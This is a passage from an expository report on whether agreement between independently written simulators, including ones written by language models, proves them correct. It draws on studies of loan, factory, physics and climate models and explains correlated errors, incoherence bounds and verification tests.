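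Abdul-Muumin and colleagues, who also found the one-day constant, report this case in a study of 86 simulators of four processes: loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory's production and orders, and jobs on a computer cluster. The two Claude models wrote some of them, as did three models with freely downloadable weights (gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B).

The models worked inside three platforms. OTF-Tools turns a document into a simulator and the code that reads the records the simulator runs on. It accepts the result if the simulator's output is close enough to some hidden recorded outcomes. DEVS-Gen builds a simulator in stages from a specification. The third platform was an ordinary coding agent, which received the same specification and ran its program once on an example. The three open models worked only in OTF-Tools.

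The researchers used 456 test questions, asked each simulator only those about the process it simulated, and scored the answers against reference programs. For the factory and the computer cluster, the original simulators and a second implementation agreed on all 216 questions. The simulators written by Claude models did well overall, with 277 wrong answers out of 6,352 (4.4%), but results varied widely between platforms.

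| Simulators by the Claude models | OTF-Tools | DEVS-Gen | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 24 | 22 | 16 |
| Questions put to them | 2,736 | 2,496 | 1,824 |
| Share answered | 87.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| Wrong answers | 243 | 34 | 0 |
| Wrong answers left after a history check | 202 | 5 | 0 |

A language model first translated each question into an exact change to the inputs. That translation was correct for all 277 wrong answers, so the faults were in the simulators.

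### The odds that never varied

At several points in the loan process, an application's route depends on a random number. The document lists each of these numbers so that they can be reused to answer what-if questions. Suppose numbers below 0.5 send an application down the first of two routes. An application that drew 0.4 would take the first route. If only 30% of applications went that way, the cut-off would be 0.3, and the same 0.4 would send the application down the second route.

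The question that all six simulators got wrong was of this kind. It asked when application c0005 would have closed if decision D2 had sent 30% of applications one way and 70% the other. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds. All six answered 47,253 seconds, the closing time in the records. The new odds should have moved an earlier application, c0004, onto a different route, but none of the six moved it.

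The history check missed this for the same reason it missed the one-day form. A simulator's output is a function f(x, a), where x is the inputs that vary between recorded periods and a is a setting that stayed at one value, a₀, throughout. A history check tests only f(x, a₀), so a program that ignores a and always computes f(x, a₀) gets a perfect score but is wrong on every question where changing a matters. For Sarah, a is the time spent on the form, and for application c0005, it is the odds at D2. More records don't help if they all have the same odds.

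This also explains why the six answers matched to the second even though many closing times were possible. A program can apply a change incorrectly in many ways, so two programs that do so will often give different answers. But a program that reproduces history and leaves the change out can only return the recorded outcome. McAllister and colleagues had warned that a conspicuous error can make a large set of possible answers behave like a small one, and returning the unchanged outcome is a very conspicuous error.

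Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 followed a change in routing odds, 33 followed a change in staff availability, and 49 followed various other changes. Some changes have no effect, so an answer that equals the recorded one can be correct.

### Would a second simulator have caught it?

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues set out to compare ways of deciding whether to trust a single answer, not to measure how often simulators fail together. They report no figures for pairs of programs, but somebody could count the pairs in their released data, and their published totals already give a lower limit on shared failures.

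The Claude models wrote six OTF-Tools programs for the loan process and six for the pharmacy process. Each program answered 20 questions about routing odds, for 240 answers in total. The DEVS-Gen programs gave only 34 wrong answers of any kind and the coding agent's programs gave none, so at least 161 of the 195 routing errors must be among those 240 answers. Even if these errors were spread as evenly as possible across the questions, about four of the six programs for a process would be wrong on each one. So when one OTF-Tools program got a routing question wrong, a second program picked at random for the same process was also wrong at least 60% of the time.

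Across all question types, when the first program was wrong, the second was also wrong at least 40% of the time. If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 9%. The 40% assumes that no errors outside routing coincided, so the true share could be well above it. We can't tell from the totals how often both programs gave the same wrong answer, but programs that leave out the same change would do so every time.

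Pairing programs from different platforms would have worked much better. The same two Claude models wrote the coding agent's programs, which gave no wrong answers, so comparing one of these with an OTF-Tools program would have exposed every error on the questions both answered. Since the same models avoided the mistake with the coding agent, it depended on the tools around them, which count as part of the generator.

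One possible reason is that the researchers gave DEVS-Gen an input format that included probabilities, and the coding agent worked from the same specification. Listing probabilities as an input strongly hints that they can change. If so, a sentence saying so in the loan office's document might have helped as much as a second platform.

A majority vote could still have failed. The coding agent's 16 programs work out to four for the loan process. If all four had answered the question about D2 and the office had pooled them with the six from OTF-Tools, the wrong answer would have won by six votes to four, although an alarm would have gone off.

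The perfect score also needs some caution, because Claude models helped write the loan and pharmacy references.

The open models' programs were wrong much more often, giving 1,161 wrong answers, about 70% of all their answers. Nearly all of these came from programs that could not reproduce the records, so a history check removed all but 18. Poor simulators like these are easier to screen out than good ones with a single hidden fault.

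### A second answer from reading the document

The study made one real comparison, between a simulator's answer and the answer Haiku worked out from the rules and records without writing or running a program. The simulator's answer counted as trusted only if the two matched.

This cut the wrong answers from 277 to 33. The reader is given the new odds in the question, so it is less likely to leave them out than a program whose code cannot represent them. But the method released an answer in only 66.7% of cases, compared with 90.0% without a check. It rejected about 1,400 correct answers along with the 244 wrong ones, so roughly six out of seven rejections were mistaken. In the remaining 33 cases, a program and a reader reached the same wrong answer by quite different methods.

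### Testing the change itself

Vouch, the researchers' own software library, slightly changes a simulator's inputs and checks whether the outputs change as the written rules require. This method doesn't need a second answer for comparison.

To test the question about Sarah's form, Vouch can add an hour to another applicant's form. That application's outcome must change, but everything that happened before the form must stay the same. When a question changes routing odds, Vouch looks up the printed random numbers, finds the first decision that the new odds must reverse, and checks that the simulator reverses it. If a question makes a technician unavailable for a morning, the technician must not start any task that morning. If a question removes an application, that application's records must disappear.

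Vouch releases an answer only if the simulator reproduces the recorded period exactly, fails none of these tests, and passes at least one test that exercises the changed input. Once a simulator fails on the odds at D2, Vouch also rejects its later answers to questions about those odds.

With these tests, 5 of the 277 wrong answers remained, but Vouch also rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. It still released an answer in 80.1% of cases and needed about one and a half extra simulator runs per question.

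The number of wrong answers left depended almost entirely on which tests were used. A history check alone left 207, and adding tests on randomly chosen kinds of input only reduced that to 205. The researchers wrote the useful tests by hand, one for each kind of change they planned to ask about. They leave open whether the method would work for faults that their tests don't target.

Asking a language model to judge the answers worked less well. When Haiku judged the same answers and kept as many as Vouch did, 1.1% of the answers it kept were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. Another version of the judge could run the simulator before deciding, but did so for only 42% of the answers it judged. As a judge, Sonnet accepted no wrong answers, but that result covers at most 101 answers from the Claude models' simulators, of which at most four were wrong.

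### After a new appraiser joins

An office will want to keep its simulator when the rules change. The researchers therefore added one worker to one group, such as a third loan appraiser, and recorded the change in the document. They reused the 31 loan and pharmacy programs the Claude models had written, without rebuilding them.

The answers were now wrong 47.1% of the time. Every program from every platform failed the history check on the new records, so Vouch released nothing. Comparison with a reader's answer released answers to 47.4% of the questions, none of them wrong, because the reader had the current document.

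Comparing the old programs with each other, even across platforms, would probably have been a poor check, because two programs that both simulate the old staffing correctly will give the same out-of-date answer. These could include the coding agent's programs, which had been perfect on the original rules.

When the researchers reworded the document without changing its meaning, Vouch released 72.1% of the answers, and again none were wrong. A history check alone released 77.5%, including 35 wrong answers.

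### Factory models that run without errors

The loan simulators shared an omission, but agents that model factories have also misread their instructions in the same ways. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 18 tasks, such as modelling a line of four machines with small buffers between them. The agents worked in SimuLean, a factory simulator that the researchers had designed for agents.

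The researchers wrote a reference model for each task and set the pass marks in advance. Output and utilisation (the share of time a machine or worker is busy) had to be within 5% of the reference, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%. Of 243 attempts, 207 passed and six used up their computing allowance. The other 30 each produced a model that built and ran normally but gave wrong results.

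| Mistake | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Counted an operator's break as working time | 15 |
| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that the task did not contain | 2 |
| Modelled a forklift's work differently from the task | 1 |

SimuLean checks that every model can be built and run briefly without an error or deadlock. This check caught none of the 30, and it caught four of the 45 faults that the researchers deliberately put into correct models.

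Both agents made the same two mistakes, which account for 24 of the 30 failures. One was in modelling the operator's break, which 15 of 18 attempts at that task got wrong. The agents stopped the two machines for the break but left the operator assigned to an unfinished part, so the operator still counted as busy. Utilisation came out at 94% instead of 88%, although the factory's output and queues were correct.

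Here, agreement between two models would have been evidence against their answer. The 18 attempts form 153 pairs. Both models are wrong in 105 pairs, both are right in three, and only one is right in 45. If all the wrong models gave the same answer of 94%, then 105 of the 108 agreeing pairs, or 97%, would have agreed on a wrong figure.

The tool seems to have contributed, as with the loan simulators, because the agents attached the break to the machines and SimuLean did not apply it to the operator. Opus also did this task three times in ordinary Python and was right each time. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the Python instructions defined busy time as time spent working on a part, which nearly gives the answer away. Still, it suggests that defining the requested output precisely can prevent a shared mistake.

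The doubled demand is harder to blame on the tool. The agents received a model that already contained the higher demand, with a message that demand "has doubled". In all nine attempts, they doubled it again. Many people might have done the same, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira classify the instruction as ambiguous. A person could have asked what it meant, but the agents never asked a question. More versions by the same agents would probably have agreed on the wrong figure.

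The researchers then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One check, which required that no worker be busy while the machine they serve is stopped, flagged all 15 operator errors without a false alarm. But they wrote the checks after seeing the failures. No check of this kind could have caught the doubled demand, because a model with four times the original demand is still internally consistent. Only somebody who knew what the instruction meant could tell that the model was wrong.

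### Three simulators against an expert's

In a larger trial, comparing simulators did expose an error. Opus rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop that makes parts for offshore wind turbines, programming it three times in Python from a written specification. The three simulators estimated 5.11 to 5.14 working days per turbine foundation, while the published model, which experts had built, estimated 4.84.

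The researchers checked the published model stage by stage rather than trusting the experts and marking all three simulators as wrong. They found that one of the model's operations occupied the wrong crane. With this corrected, the model gave 4.98 days.

The three agreeing simulators were therefore wrong too, by about 3%. Their specification came from the published model and included its bad crane rule. Before the next round, the researchers corrected that rule and changed two other handling rules. Nine new simulators, three in Python and six in SimuLean, then all came within 0.4% of the corrected model. The researchers found the bad rule because a fourth model, with a different history, gave a different answer from the first three.

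Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira conclude that building a model twice is affordable for important decisions, since each Python version cost about two dollars. Their evidence comes from one workshop and models from one company. One of the researchers had worked on the original model, which must have made the error easier to trace.

### The right program for the wrong equations

All the shared errors so far come from Claude models. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models from three companies on 220 physics problems. The models had to write input files for MOOSE, a widely used program for simulating heat, flow and mechanical stress.

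A MOOSE file lists building blocks, and each block adds one term to the equations that the program solves. For a steel rod that is heating up, the equation is

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0,

where T is temperature, t is time, ρ is density, c is heat capacity and k is conductivity. One block supplies the first term, which describes change over time, and another supplies the flow of heat. In one example, a language model left out the first block. The simulation ran without any warning, but it computed only the final, steady temperatures and nothing about how the rod gets there.

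The researchers let the models repair their files using MOOSE's error messages. After that, 74% to 83% of the files ran, by a lenient test that required only that no error appear within two seconds. But 39% to 40% of all 220 files, about half of those that ran, still described the wrong problem. Sometimes a model introduced the mistake during repair by deleting a block that caused an error message, so the program ran without a term that the physics required.

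To detect this, Song and colleagues compare equations instead of outputs. Their software reads the blocks in a file, reconstructs the equations, and checks them against the intended ones. It also checks the boundary conditions, which say what happens at the edges, such as a wall held at a fixed temperature. The score is

1 − (weight of failed checks / weight of all checks).

For example, a missing time term has a weight of 4 and a wrong boundary value a weight of 1. A file counts as wrong if it scores below 0.85.

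Comparing two simulators' files can reveal a missing term even if no test has failed yet. For example, two files can give the same result for a rod that has reached a steady temperature, even though only one contains the time term. Comparing outputs would miss the difference until somebody asked how long the rod takes to warm up.

However, the method misses wrong numbers. In another example, a model wrote a conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3, so heat spread ten times too slowly, but the equation still had the right form. Of the imperfect files, 12.5% had only errors of this kind, and their average score was 0.94. A second check on material values finds some of these errors. The method also depends on MOOSE's blocks, which list a simulator's rules. The researchers tried it on a few dozen problems in four similar systems, but a loan simulator in ordinary Python has no such list.

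When the researchers reported the mismatched terms back to the models, the share of files that ran but were wrong fell to between 28% and 31%. It may not have fallen further partly because, in practice, a language model also derives the intended equations from the description. If the model misreads the problem at that step, the file and the equations can match and both be wrong.

Did the three models make the same errors? Before any repair, the mix of mistakes was similar.

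| Share of files with this error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary condition wrong or missing | 56% | 60% | 66% |
| Term missing or added | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong coefficient | 35% | 45% | 37% |
| Wrong treatment of time | 10% | 8% | 19% |

Models with similar totals may have failed on different problems. Claude and GPT-5.4 must both have had a boundary error on at least 16% of the problems, because their error rates, 56% and 60%, add up to 116%. If the errors were independent, the overlap would be about 34%. Song and colleagues do not report the actual overlap, or whether two models ever wrote the same wrong equations.

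All three models scored lower on problems that combine heat, fluid flow and deformation of the ground (0.49, 0.37 and 0.18) than on steady heat flow (0.91, 0.84 and 0.79). Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that this shared difficulty makes the models fail together more often than they would by chance. But some failures didn't coincide. On a simple problem about a substance passing through a membrane, Claude had a perfect score and GPT-5.4 scored 0.33, so comparing their two files would have exposed the error.

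### The same invented value from four companies

The only example of models from different companies giving identical wrong values comes from *EnvSimBench* (2026), where language models act as the simulator instead of writing one. Each model reads the code for an action and predicts how the action changes the stored data.

In one example, seven models predicted the result of an action that checks a one-time password. Four of them (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7) gave the same wrong status, which was plausible for a password check but appeared nowhere in the code. Only GPT-5.4 got all four main fields right. All seven also missed a timestamp, but this doesn't suggest a shared misconception, because nobody can tell from the code when it will run.

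The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a point, so it can't show how common such matches are. They suggest that when the right value was hard to work out from the code, the models fell back on what is usual in such systems. The same could easily happen with written simulators. If the loan office's document gave no deadline for applicants to return a missing form, several models might all write in the customary 30 days, and their simulators would agree on a deadline that the office had never set.

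## What does a disagreement between simulators reveal?

A disagreement between simulators gives the manager something to investigate. If Sarah's application could have closed on only one date, and one simulator returns Wednesday while another returns Thursday, the manager can conclude that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the right date. If both simulators contain the same invented deadline, that error gives the manager no disagreement to investigate.

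*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses this idea to estimate how often generated programs are wrong.

### An error estimate without correct answers

Incoherence is the chance that two programs, written separately by the same generator for the same task, give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. The error is the chance that one such program gives a wrong output. Valentin and colleagues prove that

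incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

When two simulators give different outputs for the same question, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If pairs of loan simulators from the same model disagree on 6% of questions, the average simulator must be wrong on at least 3%. For simulators from two different models, the two models' average error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement.

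The true error can be much higher than this minimum. The gap is

error − incoherence/2 = P(both wrong, same answer) + ½ P(both wrong, different answers).

In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, each version was wrong on 5% of questions, and two versions gave the same wrong answer on 1.69%. They would disagree on 6.62% of questions, which implies an error rate of at least half that, or 3.31%. This is 1.69 points below the actual rate because it misses the shared wrong answers. If every simulator contains the one-day constant and is otherwise correct, incoherence on Sarah's question is zero.

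Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models and two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers generated 1,000 inputs per task and, for each input, compared two programs picked at random from the ten. Both collections include correct programs, which they used as the oracle.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
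|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
| Minimum error implied by incoherence | 6% | 3% |
| Tasks with errors on which the comparison found a disagreement | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks where it found none | 19% | 5% |

The third row counts tasks, although the researchers describe it as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A task on which one program in ten has a rare error counts as much as a task on which all ten are wrong, and the disagreement does not show which programs are wrong.

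The last row should worry the loan office more, because the programs were still wrong on 19% of inputs for MBPP tasks where the comparison found no disagreement. Some of these errors may have occurred because the description was unclear and all ten programs made the same reasonable guess, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, but a loan office's rules can be unclear too.

Comparing more programs catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When GPT-4o wrote the MBPP programs, comparing two per task detected errors in 40% of the tasks that had them, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%. The cost for all 426 tasks rose from about $2 to $9 and then $44. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised detection only from 68% to 74%. Making the model's output more random raised detection from 54% to 81%, although the extra randomness may also introduce new, scattered errors that are easy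 to detect.

Ranking the 16 models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them against the correct answers, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. An office without an oracle could therefore use incoherence to help choose a generator. But a model that always wrote the same wrong program would have zero incoherence and rank first.

Valentin and colleagues also say that the measure never raises a false alarm. This follows from their assumption that every input has exactly one correct output, which often doesn't hold for simulators.

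### Rounding on either side of a limit

Suppose the loan office adds three risk scores and sends an application to a second appraiser if the total is above 0.6. Sarah's scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Computers usually store such decimals as binary fractions, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so the order of addition can affect the last digit:

0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

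Because of a difference in the sixteenth decimal place, the first simulator sends Sarah's application to a second appraiser, who starts work the next morning, and the second simulator skips that step. The application closes on Thursday in the first simulator and on Wednesday in the second, though no reviewer would find a mistake in either program.

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results when versions base decisions on numbers of limited precision. Allowing a margin doesn't remove the problem, because if both simulators treated totals up to 0.601 as within the limit, they could still disagree about applications with a total of about 0.601. The ambiguous angle comparison in the coding agents' launch programs was a related case.

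In this example, the office could avoid the problem by storing the scores as the whole numbers 1, 2 and 3, with a limit of 6, because computers add small whole numbers exactly. That doesn't work for quantities such as square roots or growth rates. For those, each simulator could report how close every decision came to its limit, so a reviewer can recognize a near tie.

### Small differences that grow

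Even without a sharp limit, some processes magnify tiny differences. Suppose two correct weather simulators start 10⁻¹⁶ apart because of rounding, and the gap doubles every simulated day. After t days the gap is 10⁻¹⁶ × 2ᵗ, which is still negligible after a month but reaches about 0.9 after 53 days. From then on, the two forecasts for a particular day are nearly unrelated.

Simulations of a loan office usually recover more easily from a small difference. If a file arrives a second after closing time in one simulation, it waits until morning and may delay the files behind it, but once the queue empties, the two simulations can return to the same state. For processes that don't recover like this, it makes more sense to compare the first few steps, or averages over many runs, as climate researchers do with their models.

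### Why a shared seed is not enough

Random draws can also make two correct simulators disagree. A shared seed stops helping once a question removes an application from the queue. It can fail even without such a change, because the two simulators may use the same random numbers for different purposes.

Suppose a draw below 0.5 means that an applicant must send more documents, and the seed produces 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. One simulator makes the draws as applications arrive, so Ann gets 0.4, Ben 0.8 and Cara 0.2, and Ann and Cara must send documents. Another makes them as staff open the files, and the staff open Ben's file first, then Ann's. Ben gets 0.4 and Ann 0.8, so Ben must send documents and Ann need not, even though both simulators apply the right odds.

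The earlier remedy, fixing each draw in advance for a particular application and step, is called common random numbers. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also tie each draw to a particular visit, because an application can return to the same step. The rule for turning a draw into an outcome must also be explicit. If one simulator asks for documents when the draw is below 0.5 and another when it is above 0.5, both ask with the right probability but disagree about every applicant.

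Common random numbers also help when the manager compares averages. If A and B are the results of two simulators on the same run,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose each simulator's result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 hours. With separate draws, the covariance is zero, and after 100 runs the average difference has a standard error of about 42 minutes. A real difference of half an hour would be hard to distinguish from random variation. If shared draws give the two results a correlation of 0.98, the standard error falls to 6 minutes, which is small enough to detect the half-hour difference. Without shared draws, the office would need about 5,000 runs for the same precision.

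### A rule that nobody had settled

Specifications also leave choices open, and sometimes nobody notices until two simulators disagree. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) describes such a case. Robert Axelrod had written a small model of how culture spreads. Each village on a square grid has five cultural traits and occasionally copies one from a neighbour, more often if the two are already similar. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the result is the number of distinct cultural regions left.

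Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had a much larger model, Sugarscape, in which people also move, trade and fight. They switched off most of this and adapted the rest to reproduce Axelrod's results, using a draft of his paper but not his code. Axelrod's model was simple, but the four researchers still had to meet to settle ambiguities. Two months later, Axtell noticed that the programs still differed, since Axelrod's changed the active village and Sugarscape changed its neighbour.

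With that corrected, the two models gave statistically indistinguishable results in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the largest grid, 20 by 20, where Axelrod's model left an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape left 9.23. The cause was a difference in procedure that the researchers had noticed but considered too small to matter. Sugarscape went through all the villages in random order before starting again, while Axelrod's program picked a village at random every time, so some villages could act several times before others acted once. When Axtell and his colleagues switched Sugarscape to Axelrod's method, the gap in results disappeared.

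Both methods fit the description "villages act in random order", so the disagreement revealed a choice that affects the answer, not a fault in either program. Finding that choice is just as useful to anyone relying on the model. At the loan office, this would be like finding that closing dates depend on which of two files staff open first when both arrive in the same minute. The manager can then ask the staff which one they open first.

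Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of equivalence. Two models are numerically identical if they give the same numbers. They are distributionally equivalent if a statistical test cannot tell their spreads of results apart. They are relationally equivalent if their results follow the same pattern, for example if adding an appraiser shortens the wait in both. On the 20-by-20 grid, the models were relationally but not distributionally equivalent, because both produced fewer regions on that grid, the largest, than on the 10-by-10 one. A manager who only wants to know whether a third appraiser would help may need only relational equivalence, but Sarah's closing date requires numerical identity.

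As the researchers themselves point out, two models may meet the second standard only because the test had too few runs to detect a difference. For the 20-by-20 grid, they ran each model 40 times and plotted the share of runs that ended with at most a given number of regions. The two curves were up to 0.5 apart, and with 40 runs of each model, a gap above 0.304 is significant at the 5% level. With ten runs of each, the threshold would have been about 0.6, and the models would have passed as equivalent. Nine of the twelve comparisons used only ten runs. Axtell and colleagues suggest counting models as equivalent only if the data show that they differ by less than a stated margin.

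### Nine packages and one set of echoes

*How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) gives managers a strong reason not to dismiss most disagreements, even though so many harmless explanations are available. Hatton and Roberts compared commercial packages that process seismic data, the underground echoes that oil companies use to decide where to drill. Rival companies had developed the packages in secret, but many of the methods came from the same published mathematics.

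In *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997), nine packages processed the same recordings through a sequence of 14 published algorithms, with settings fixed by a 46-page document. The researchers compared the results after each step and checked their analysis with two separately written programs.

After the first step, which only read and reformatted the data, the packages' results agreed to within 0.001%, or about six significant figures. The spread was around 8% by the fourth comparison point and 30% to 100% in the middle of the sequence. When the data were ready for a geologist to interpret, it was again around 100%, which left about one significant figure when geologists needed two or three. Hatton says the differences were large enough to put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

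Some of the differences were clearly mistakes. Results from different packages were often shifted by one or two time steps, a common programming error in which a count starts at the wrong number. The researchers corrected these shifts before measuring the spread, so the figures above do not include them. They also reported several conspicuous discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time. Correcting the fault removed the discrepancy.

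Hatton concludes that faults caused the disagreement in general. The evidence for the conspicuous cases is good, but he gives no count of them, and the smaller differences could have other causes. His best argument against blaming rounding is that one package gave results that agreed to four figures when run on different computers with different compilers. That rules out the hardware as the main cause. But separately written programs can vary the arrangement of a calculation more than a compiler does, so rounding may have contributed more than his comparison suggests.

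Vague rules increased the disagreement. On 20 other algorithms, for which companies used their own variants, the packages disagreed two to seven times as much. A loan office's rules are probably more like these algorithms than like published mathematics.

### How large a difference should count?

If an office ignores small differences to avoid wasting time on harmless ones, it will miss some errors. Suppose two simulators answer 1,000 questions. On 950, both are correct apart from harmless differences, and on the other 50, one of them is wrong. This table uses invented figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

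| Ignore differences up to | False alarms | Missed errors | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 minute | 20 | 5 | 69% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 15 | 88% |

No sensible tolerance would remove the five false alarms that remain at one hour, because they come from cases like Sarah's risk score, where correct programs took different routes.

The best tolerance depends on how bad a missed error is compared with having to investigate an alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the one-second tolerance is best, with a total loss of 100 units against 115 and 190 for the others. If it is only twice as bad, the one-hour tolerance is best, at 70 units against 75 and 100. A reasonable starting point is the smallest difference that would change the manager's decision, although a serious fault can produce only a small difference. In the welding workshop described earlier, the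 three simulators and the experts' model differed by about 6%, so a 10% tolerance would have hidden the misplaced crane.

With more than two simulators, a tolerance can also make it unclear which ones agree. Suppose three simulators give closing times of 10:00:00, 10:00:50 and 10:01:40, and the tolerance is one minute. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) warn that this problem gets worse as the number of versions grows.

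### Which simulator is wrong?

When two simulators give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The manager could trust the simulator with the better record. If simulator A is wrong on 2% of questions and B on 10%, and they fail independently, then only A is wrong on 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of questions and only B on 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8%. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is B about 84% of the time. But those error rates have to be measured on questions with known answers, and they may not apply to a change that the records never contained.

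Among the seismic packages, how well a package did at one step was a poor guide to how it did at the next. One package did badly throughout, but otherwise the package furthest from the rest changed from step to step. The results also fell into distinct groups with a few outliers, so siding with the largest group would have meant just trusting the most common approach. In the welding workshop, both sides of the disagreement were wrong.

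Comparing intermediate results, as Hatton and Roberts did after each algorithm, is more informative. The loan office could have every simulator print a log of events and look for the first event that differs. If Sarah's logs match until the form, but one simulator finishes it after a second and the other after a day, the manager has a single rule to check. The manager can do that by reading the document or asking the staff, without working out by hand when the whole application would have closed.

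## How much does agreement between simulators prove?

If two logs match throughout, the manager has no rule to check and must decide how far to trust the shared answer. Climate scientists have had this problem for decades. Nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2090s, so research centres run their own climate models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, then compare the results. If two dozen models agree that a region will get drier, they may be right, or they may share a mistake.

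### Families of climate models

Climate research groups borrow code from each other and build new models out of old ones. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) showed that these relationships are visible in the models' output. It clustered models by how similar their temperature and rainfall patterns were in control runs, which simulate a climate under unchanging conditions. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

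In a follow-up, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that the next generation of climate models matched observations better and that the worst models had disappeared. But most of the new models were closely related to their predecessors, and some shared code with each other, so agreement between the two generations was not independent confirmation.

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the code of 167 climate models from 38 centres and sorted the models into 14 families, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). Eos reported that they concentrated on atmospheric physics because the treatment of clouds probably contributes most to the uncertainty about future warming. The three largest families supplied about 70% of the models in the latest international comparison, up from 52% in the one before.

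A simple average gives large families of related models more influence just because they have more members. One family of six, descended from a model by Britain's Hadley Centre, had above-average estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Kuma and colleagues gave less weight to each member of a large family, the average estimate for the latest models fell by about 0.25°C.

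Models with a common ancestor didn't always produce similar results, though. The two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, each covered a wide range of estimates, partly because each modeling group adjusts the settings of a shared component to suit its own model. These two families also share an ancestor, from which they split in the 1980s. The researchers counted them separately because both are so large, so the number of families depends partly on how far back ancestry is traced.

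### Ten simulators that count as two

Suppose the manager wants to know how long the average application would take with a third appraiser. Ten simulators each give an estimate, and the manager takes the mean. Let the error of each estimate have variance σ², and let the errors of any two simulators have correlation ρ. The mean of n estimates then has an error with variance

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

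because the sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The mean of k independent errors would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of simulators:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten simulators and a correlation of 0.5, k is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of simulators is worth more than two independent ones. If each simulator is typically wrong by 2 days, the mean of ten independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 0.6 days. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of ten is typically wrong by about 1.5 days, and the mean of a thousand by about 1.4.

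Comparing the ten estimates doesn't reveal their shared error, because it shifts them all together. The differences between them reflect only the errors they don't share. In this example, the estimates' standard deviation would be about 1.4 days. A manager who assumed the errors were independent would divide that by √10 and expect the mean to be off by 0.45 days, less than a third of the true figure.

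This formula is about averages of numerical errors and can be badly misleading when applied to right and wrong answers. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, two versions' failures have a correlation of 0.3, so the formula treats twenty versions as about three independent ones. That is too pessimistic, because an answer that three independent versions agree on would be wrong about once in 7,000 cases, while one that all twenty agree on is almost never wrong. If every version also contains the fault that affects 1% of questions, the formula is too optimistic. It treats the twenty as slightly more than two independent versions, whose agreed answer would be wrong at most 0.4% of the time, but the twenty versions' agreed answer is wrong 1.4% of the time.

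### How many climate models are there?

*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999 on 35 quantities, including rainfall, wind and sea temperature. It mapped each model's error in each quantity at every point of a grid, dividing the error by the observed variability there so that errors in wet and dry regions would be comparable.

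The models' error maps looked alike. For rainfall, each model's error map had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.81 with the average of all the maps. Across the 35 quantities, the average correlation between two different models' error maps ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

Pennell and Reichler then removed the part of each map that matched the average error, and estimated how many independent models the remainder represented. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between models. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one pattern of error, and

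effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the 24 models had nothing in common, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the result would be 24²/24 = 24. If all the maps were identical, one eigenvalue would be 24 and the rest would be zero, so the result would be 1. The result for the real models was about 7.5.

The other method compares errors at two distant places across the models. With 24 independent models, any correlation between these errors would be due to chance and fairly close to zero. The actual correlations varied about as widely as they would with nine independent models.

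Shared origins explain little of this shortfall. Nine pairs of models had clearly related errors, and both models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Yet removing six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%. Kim and colleagues found much the same among language models. Avoiding models with known shared origins is sensible, but most of the similarity in errors may remain.

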